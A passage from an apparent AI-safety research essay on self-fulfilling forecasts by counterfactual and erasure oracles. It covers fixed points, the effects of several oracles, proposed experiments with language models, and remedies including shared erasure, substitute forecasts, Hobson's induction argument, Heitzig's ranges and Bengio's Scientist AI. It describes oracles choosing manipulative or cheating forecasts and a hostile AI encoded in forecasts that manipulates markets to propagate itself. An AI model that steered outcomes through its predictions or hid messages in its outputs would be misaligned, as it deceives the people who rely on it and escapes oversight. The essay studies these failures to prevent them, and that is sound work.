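| Counterfactual | 1 | 1 on erased turns |

The deluded oracle reached the worse fixed point, 4, because the slope there is about −0.83, so its average settles, while the slope of 2 at the other fixed point pushes forecasts away. Runs that fell below −2 continued down to the lower limit. The oracle's errors were smaller while it was still learning than after it had converged.

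The low-bandwidth oracle found −2 because it compared errors instead of following outcomes. It chose −3 just as often, although −3 is not a fixed point, because both answers earn the same score. With a longer list of answers, it found the cheat. The counterfactual oracle settled at 1, the average outcome when the published answer is 0. It gained nothing from the cheat, which works only if people read 2.5.

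Armstrong simulated only one oracle at a time, but his response function can be used to work out what a second counterfactual oracle would do. Suppose each oracle has one in ten of its forecasts erased, independently of the other, and that when one forecast is erased, people read the other if it is visible, so r is 0.9. Starting from the single oracle's answer of 1 and ignoring the region around 2.5, the pair would settle at about 3.8, close to the fixed point the deluded oracle usually reached. The variance of the outcome would rise from 1 to nearly 15. The erasures would still remove each oracle's reason to cheat, but they would no longer keep the forecasts near the baseline.

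### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction with several counterfactual oracles. Armstrong's simulation has erasures but only one oracle. The market experiments have several forecasters but no hidden forecasts and no baseline. Hudson's experiment tests whether competing predictors manipulate a decision-maker, but it doesn't vary which of the others' forecasts each predictor expects people to read.

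A direct test could use language models as the oracles and a short program as their readers. The experimenter would choose both b and f, so she would know the right answer under every hypothesis. The response should be steep enough to separate oracles that find the fixed point from oracles that take only a step or two. One suitable choice is b = 0.8 and

f(p) = 0.04 + 0.9p,

which has its fixed point at 0.40. The table shows what two erasure oracles would forecast if each ignored the other, if each assumed that the other would simply answer b, and if they reached an equilibrium.

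| Leak probability r | Ignores the other oracle | Takes one step | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

Forecasts that stayed above 0.75 even at r = 1 would be strong evidence against the claim that capable oracles reason their way to a fixed point. A forecast of 0.40 would support the claim, but the experimenter should then change b to 0.2 without changing f. Oracles at the fixed point would still answer 0.40, while oracles that take one step would answer 0.22.

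Experiments should also vary the number of oracles separately. Under the erasure design, adding identical oracles should not change the forecast as long as r stays the same. Under the non-existence design, the forecast should fall from 0.76 with two oracles to 0.66 with five and 0.55 with ten. A self-defeating response would be a harder test. In the cyberattack example, a sixth non-existence oracle should reverse the forecast of the first five, and a model that always reasons to the same depth would miss the reversal.

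*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses a method that would suit this comparison. Four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, play against opponents who take from zero to nine steps of reasoning, so the correct answer always requires exactly one step more than the opponent takes. In one condition the prompt describes the opponent's depth, and in the other the model must infer it from past moves. A separate model, which isn't told which opponent each player faced, extracts the numbers from the player's written reasoning. The same method could show whether an oracle's wrong forecast comes from misjudging the other oracles or from miscounting the steps.

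Prompting a model to act as a counterfactual oracle tests only whether it can follow the reasoning. To test whether training produces such forecasts, the experimenter would have to score models on hidden answers alone and let r determine how often the other model's forecast is visible. A gentler slope would be better, because learning from outcomes is slow when the response is steep. At r = 1, oracles that answer with the average of past outcomes would still have roughly 40 per cent of their original distance to the fixed point to cover after 10,000 scored rounds if the slope were 0.9, compared with about 1 per cent if it were 0.5.

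## Ways to remove or control the fixed points

Two counterfactual oracles drift away from the baseline because each one is asked about a world where people can still read the other's forecast. Most remedies either keep people from reading that forecast or have the oracle assume that they don't. Two proposals from 2026 instead let people read and react to the system's answer, but restrict how the system picks it.

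Heitzig's startup is a useful test case because its response function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and its baseline of 0.4 is not one of them. Suppose two investment firms each ask their own oracle how likely the startup is to succeed, and the founder and other investors read whatever the firms publish.

### Erasing every answer together

The least demanding remedy is to change only the timing of Armstrong's erasures. If both firms hide their forecasts on the same occasions, nobody has read either forecast when the oracles are scored, so both oracles do best by answering 0.40. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke identify this as the answer users want.

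Shared erasure sets the leak probability r to 0. The table solves the leak-probability equation for this schedule and for three looser ones.

| How the firms hide forecasts | r | Forecast | Chance of success after people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately and almost never | 1 | 0.10, 0.80 or 0.90 | 0.10, 0.80 or 0.90 |
| Separately, one in fifty | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Together about half the time | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
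| Always together | 0 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

In this example, the firms can easily remove the extra equilibria near 0.8 and 0.9. These disappear once r falls below about 0.99, which happens if each firm separately hides slightly more than one forecast in a hundred. But the remaining equilibrium is close to the pessimistic fixed point, and only coordination brings it back to the baseline. If a common random draw hides both forecasts on one question in a hundred, and each firm hides a further one in a hundred by its own draw, r is still about 0.49.

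Firms that draw random numbers separately will rarely hide their forecasts on the same question. If each firm hides one forecast in a hundred, two firms will both hide theirs on one question in 10,000, and three firms will all do so on one in a million. They could tell each other afterwards which forecasts they had hidden and score their oracles only on the questions where every firm had hidden its forecast, but they would wait a very long time for enough data. If they share a draw, such as a random number that a public body publishes every day, they can all hide their forecasts on the same one question in a hundred.

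The best objection is that a single firm outside the agreement can undo it. Suppose nine firms share a draw and a tenth does not. Investors read the tenth firm's forecast when the nine are silent, and they almost always have the nine firms' forecasts when the tenth hides its own. Each side's oracle therefore predicts a world in which investors have read the other side's forecast, so the two-company equations apply again. The tenth firm also has a reason to stay out, because its forecast is worth most when nobody else has one.

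The damage the tenth firm does depends on the chance that investors would notice its forecast. If that chance is one in ten, r is 0.1 for the other nine firms and their oracles answer 0.39 instead of 0.40. Shared erasure can therefore still work if a few obscure firms stay out of it, but not if a prominent one does.

Deciding which questions the draw should cover is also hard. Donald Hobson gives an extreme example in a comment on *Hyperrationality and Acausal Trade Break Oracles*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields, and both publish numbers that encode the same hostile AI. That AI then manipulates shares and crops so that the actual prices and yields encode it again. When the crop oracle forecasts a world without itself, the share-price oracle has still released the AI there, so the crop forecast is correct. Hiding only the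 crop forecasts at both firms wouldn't break this loop.

The silence also has to last until the question resolves. If the firms hide a forecast of next quarter's chip prices on Monday and publish a new one on Tuesday, the recorded outcome reflects Tuesday's forecast. A question about the industry in twenty years would require twenty years of silence, so shared erasure is practical only for questions that resolve soon.

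Operators who dislike going without an answer could hide fewer answers instead of asking again. A LessWrong post on asking again after an erasure points out that asking a fixed number of times has the same effect as lowering the original erasure probability. If a firm hides one answer in twenty and allows one repeat, it goes without an answer on one question in 400. It could instead hide one answer in 400 and never repeat a question, though its oracle would then learn more slowly.

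### A fixed substitute for every oracle

Hudson and Treutlein attribute many of the problems with removing an oracle to people looking for another forecast when they lose one. They suggest replacing the missing forecast with one from a simpler oracle that produces a fixed set of probabilities. The real oracle then predicts what would happen if people read the simpler oracle's forecast.

Suppose every oracle makes its forecast as if people read only the substitute's forecast s. Each oracle's best answer is then f(s), however many oracles there are. For the startup, a substitute forecast fixed at 0.5 leads to a forecast of about 0.42. Hudson and Treutlein also mention using a prior, which puts a weight on each possible forecast. Equal weights from 0 to 1 give 0.46, the average of the response function f over that range.

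The assumption has to cover every oracle. In the chip market, a substitute of 0.8 gives f(0.8) = 0.60. If each of two oracles replaced only *itself* with the substitute, and buyers averaged the two forecasts they read, the equation would be

p = f((0.8 + p)/2),

and both oracles would answer about 0.53. Part of the mutual influence would remain.

The main objection is that somebody has to choose the substitute, and for the startup this choice can produce any answer from 0.05 to 0.95. The choice can have a large effect even when nobody intends it. If one startup in ten succeeds, a designer might reasonably use 0.1 as the substitute, and every oracle would then answer 0.1, the pessimistic fixed point.

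Hudson and Treutlein see a danger in letting the oracle influence the choice of model, but think that specifying one in advance could be quite easy. A designer who fixes one simple rule for all questions can't adjust it to help or harm one founder, and outsiders can inspect the rule. This takes the choice away from the system that answers the question, though it doesn't make the substitute neutral.

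The designer must also avoid adjusting the substitute s to make published forecasts more accurate, because this can lead to a fixed point. Once people read the forecast f(s), the true probability becomes f(f(s)), which equals f(s) if s is a fixed point. Replacing the substitute each year with the oracles' latest forecast has a similar effect. In the chip market, a starting substitute of 0.80 would lead to forecasts of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45 in successive years, the same forecasts as those of a growing chain of non-existence oracles.

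Developers could train for this assumption by occasionally publishing s in place of every oracle's forecast and scoring the hidden answers. Armstrong's simulation of a single counterfactual oracle worked this way, with 0 as the substitute. With several owners, the replacements again need a common draw. Without one, the oracles learn the solution of

p = (1 − r) f(s) + r f(p),

which is the leak-probability equation with f(s) in place of the baseline. The advantage over plain erasure is that people always have something to read, so they have less reason to ask another oracle.

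### Worlds without readable oracles

A more demanding approach has each oracle predict a world in which nobody *can* build an oracle. People there have no successor to turn to, so the answer is the baseline for any number of oracles. Complete shared erasure also brings r to 0 if all the owners cooperate, so this assumption is not always necessary, although Hudson and Treutlein regard it as necessary for avoiding fixed points between interacting counterfactual oracles.

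The drawback is that such a world differs from ours in ways that have nothing to do with reading forecasts. AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips. If nobody could build an oracle, many of those companies might not exist, and a forecast of chip prices in their absence would be of little use to a buyer. Hudson and Treutlein give another example. People in a world without AI might still produce useful research on how to make AI safe, but they wouldn't produce good policies for delaying the deployment of very capable AI.

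A milder assumption is that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions, as if a law of nature prevented it. Under this assumption, the AI companies and their demand for chips still exist, but the oracle has no reason to expect a successor, since people couldn't read the successor's answers either.

People who can't read one oracle will build another that works, which is a good objection to assuming that only one oracle's answer stays hidden. If every oracle's answer is assumed to stay hidden, a better objection is that people would stop paying for oracles they could never read. Over twenty years, the companies that build them would shrink or close, and the imagined world would start to resemble one without oracles. So the milder assumption is closer to our world for predicting next quarter's prices, but its advantage may disappear for long-range questions.

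Both assumptions require defining an oracle, which is as hard here as it is when counting oracles. Hudson and Treutlein think that it isn't feasible to exclude every machine that predicts anything, and that any narrower definition will probably exclude some harmless systems while leaving some influential ones.

An imperfect definition may still be good enough if people are unlikely to read the forecasters it misses. If there is a one in ten chance that people would read one of them (r = 0.1), the startup forecast is 0.39, only one point below the baseline. The effect is small because each oracle gives the missed forecasters little weight. The definition fails if it misses a forecaster that everyone reads.

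The lack of a training method is harder to overcome, since no real question resolves in a world where oracles are impossible. The milder assumption is easier to train on, because a complete shared erasure makes it true for one question over one period. Nobody has read any oracle's answer to that question, and developers can observe what happens. The oracle would then have to extend what it learned to questions that are too broad or too distant to erase.

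*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests placing the erasures in the system's planning model instead. A designer could edit that model so that nobody in it reads any oracle, without hiding anything from real users. Hudson and Treutlein also consider giving a language model a description of the counterfactual world and asking it to continue. Either way, nobody can check the answer against an outcome. Hudson and Treutlein warn that training may then favour imagined worlds that are easy to predict over accurate ones.

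### Hobson's induction argument

Hobson's solution to the problem of share prices and crop yields is for each oracle to assume that its algorithm outputs nothing. This assumption is a logical counterfactual. It is about the result of a computation rather than about one machine, so it applies wherever the algorithm runs, including inside another oracle's simulation of the world.

The argument starts with a single counterfactual oracle, which Hobson takes to be safe. With two oracles, the crop oracle predicts for a world in which its own algorithm is silent. The share-price oracle is the only oracle in that world, so it is safe by the first step. With three, each oracle predicts for a world with two, and the same reasoning extends to any number. No oracle's answer depends on itself, which removes the self-referential loops.

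This can stop the hostile AI from spreading. A lone share-price oracle predicts ordinary prices, so the crop oracle predicts ordinary yields unless an ordinary price forecast would lead to something dangerous.

But the same reasoning produces the chain of non-existence oracles, in which each answer depends on the answer with one oracle fewer. People in the imagined world still read the lone oracle's forecast. For the startup, two oracles with different algorithms would answer 0.31 instead of 0.40, and seven would answer 0.11. In the cyberattack example, a sixth oracle reverses the forecast of the first five. The induction therefore guarantees that no answer depends on itself, but it doesn't keep the answers near the baseline.

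If every oracle runs the same algorithm, the assumption that this algorithm is silent covers all of them at once, and each answers 0.40. Logical counterfactuals therefore work best for a company that runs many copies of one oracle, and give less protection against a competitor's oracle with a different design.

The argument also requires that, in the crop oracle's simulated world, the share-price oracle predicts that nobody reads a crop forecast. If it instead predicts that people read the usual forecast, its answer depends on the crop oracle again and the loop returns. Hobson replies that each oracle should search its simulated world for all processes with the same logical structure as itself and delete their outputs. That would also remove models of the oracle inside other predictors.

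It is unclear how close the match has to be. A competitor might predict the crop oracle's forecasts from a chart of its past forecasts, without copying any of its reasoning. Deleting only exact copies would leave the chart in place, while deleting everything that can predict the forecasts might also remove much of the evidence about crops.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

Heitzig objects that counterfactual answers describe the wrong world. He thinks people consult an oracle because they want the answer to influence them, so he would keep that influence and prevent the system from choosing among several self-consistent answers.

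He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, following a rule that leaves it no choice about which set to report. The function f(C) gives the true probability after people have read the set C. When C contains a single number, f is the ordinary response function. When C is empty, which amounts to declining to answer, f(C) is the baseline of 0.4.

One might ask only that f(C) fall inside C. This is too weak, because it allows the sets {0.1} and {0.9}, and the oracle would again have to choose between them. It also allows the useless answer "somewhere from 0 to 1". Heitzig therefore requires

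C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

Readers may act on any part of the set given as the answer, and the resulting probability must still lie in the full set. Every value in the set must also be the probability that results when readers act on some part of it.

To show that a suitable set exists, let F(C) be the set of all outcomes that can follow when people act on some subset of C. Making C larger can only add outcomes to F(C), because every subset of the old set is also a subset of the new one. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees that there is a smallest set for which F(C) = C, and the oracle reports that set. Unlike the intermediate value theorem, this theorem doesn't require a continuous response, and it gives a particular answer instead of showing only that one exists. The reported set always includes the baseline, since the empty set is a subset of every set.

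The answer is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. Heitzig proves that it then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach from there. The theorem has two conditions:

- The response to single numbers is continuous and never falls.
- Announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside the range of outcomes that its individual values would produce.

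For the startup, the calculation begins at 0.40. People's response to 0.40 is 0.31, so the interval expands to 0.31–0.40. The response to 0.31 extends it to 0.23–0.40, and the lower end keeps falling towards 0.1. The final interval, 0.1–0.4, covers the forecasts of every chain of non-existence oracles.

Heitzig's full model of the startup violates the second condition. In his model, a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success towards 0.4. If she reads "0.98 to 1", her chance is about 0.941, although any single number in that range would give at least 0.945. The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 is still correct for this model. If she reads any range within it, her chance is a weighted average of 0.4 and a number between 0.1 and 0.31, so it stays in the interval. Heitzig calculates that an oracle allowed to report any set of numbers would report everything from 0.10 to about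 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40.

The rule's weakness is that it leaves out 0.9, a forecast that would come true if the oracle made it. Heitzig accepts this because 0.9 can't be reached from the baseline, but he also offers an "even-handed" version that must include every fixed point, which gives 0.1 to 0.9. Choosing between these versions is a modelling decision that leaves the designer some discretion, but the designer makes it once, before anyone asks about a particular startup.

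The rule also leaves the oracle's influence in place. In Heitzig's model, the founder's chance of success is about 0.22 after she reads "0.1 to 0.4", compared with 0.31 after she reads the counterfactual answer of 0.40. The range describes her situation more truthfully but is worse for her. With the even-handed range, her chance would be about 0.41.

The interval theorem doesn't apply to self-defeating forecasts, but a smallest self-consistent interval still exists. In the cyberattack example, if announcing a range has no effects beyond those of its individual values, the interval starts at 0.60 and expands until it covers 0.05 to 0.95. An interval this wide gives almost no information about the attack, but its width shows that the outcome depends heavily on the announcement. Five oracles that all answer 0.95 would give no sign of this dependence.

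### Audited rules for choosing a forecast

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI that separates predicting from deciding what to publish. The Predictor learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data, and its training must never reward it for the consequences of its answers. A surrounding program, the Scaffold, decides which answers to publish.

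The Predictor treats a published forecast as an intervention, as if somebody outside the system had set its value. For the startup, the Scaffold can query the chance of success with the published forecast set to 0.3, and an accurate Predictor will return 0.22. Setting the forecast changes what the Predictor forecasts about the future but isn't evidence about the past. Each query has one correct answer, so the Predictor never has to find a fixed point.

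Fixed points matter only when the Scaffold decides what to publish. Bengio and colleagues want the published number q to satisfy

q = Q(success | the published forecast is set to q),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. For the startup, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all qualify. The Scaffold chooses among such candidates by explicit rules that people have audited. Acceptable rules include measures of calibration, the size of any remaining error in the equation, and a preference for the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. If no fixed point exists, the Scaffold can publish the number that comes closest to satisfying the equation.

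A guardrail can also withhold the forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with saying nothing. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the bank-run example, the chance of a run is 0.2 if nothing is published. Publishing 0.9 would multiply the odds of a run by 36, publishing 0.6 would multiply them by six, and publishing 0.1 would lower them. A guardrail that lets the odds triple at most would therefore allow only the forecast of 0.1.

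If the baseline chance of a run is 0.7, the chain of non-existence oracles rises to 0.9, while a Scaffold that favors less harm selects 0.1. But the guardrail has a problem here, because silence would leave the bank with a 70% chance of a run. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison assumes silence is the cautious option, and that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis.

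One objection is that this approach chooses a forecast for its effects, which the designers of oracles hoped to avoid. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Scaffold responds to consequences, but argue that the choice is safer in visible code than in the Predictor's learned behaviour. Somebody must still specify what counts as harm, which they call an important and very difficult question and leave open. The answer is easy for a bank run but harder for the startup, where the founder wants a forecast of 0.9 and a rival company would prefer 0.1.

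Heitzig suggests his smallest self-consistent set as a rule for the Scaffold, because it requires no judgement about harm. He notes that the two designs don't fit together perfectly, since the Scaffold publishes one forecast and his rule gives a set. The set could still guide the decision to publish, withhold or defer, for example by comparing its highest probability of harm with a limit.

Both designs avoid hidden answers, but they need accurate estimates of how people would respond to forecasts that nobody has published. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. These cases could teach the Predictor how such effects work in general, but they are weaker evidence about how one founder's investors would react to an announcement of 0.9.

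### Several such systems at once

Neither design has a proof that covers several independent systems. Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for one Predictor and leave interacting Predictors to future work. Heitzig's construction has a single oracle, and people have no forecast when it stays silent.

His range loses its connection to the baseline when there is a second oracle. Suppose two companies use his interval rule in the chip market, and buyers average the midpoints of the two ranges. A single oracle would report 0.4 to 0.8. With two oracles, if one gave no answer, buyers would still read the other's range, so the baseline of 0.8 drops out of the calculation. The only equilibrium is for both oracles to report exactly 0.40. The second oracle makes the forecast look more precise, although nobody has learned anything new about chips.

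The choice that Heitzig removed returns in the startup example. If one oracle reports 0.1, the rule requires the other to report 0.1, and if one reports 0.9, the other must report 0.9. The pair therefore has more than one possible answer, even though the rule leaves neither oracle a choice.

Two Scientist AI systems have a similar problem. They avoid the lasting disagreements of erasure oracles, because both predict the actual world, in which both forecasts are published. But suppose one firm's audited rule favours 0.9, the other's favours 0.1, and investors average the two forecasts. Once one firm has published its favoured forecast, the other's forecast will come true only if it is the same number. The startup's chances therefore depend on which firm publishes first, and auditing either rule alone wouldn't reveal this.

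The owners could agree to treat all their reports as one. Each oracle would calculate the range assuming that every other oracle reports the same range, and "no answer" would mean that they are all silent. In the chip market, each would then report 0.4 to 0.8 again. Scaffolds could similarly share one rule for choosing a fixed point. Such an agreement requires no random draw or hidden forecasts, so the owners have less to do than under shared erasure, but a prominent forecaster who stays outside can still undo it.
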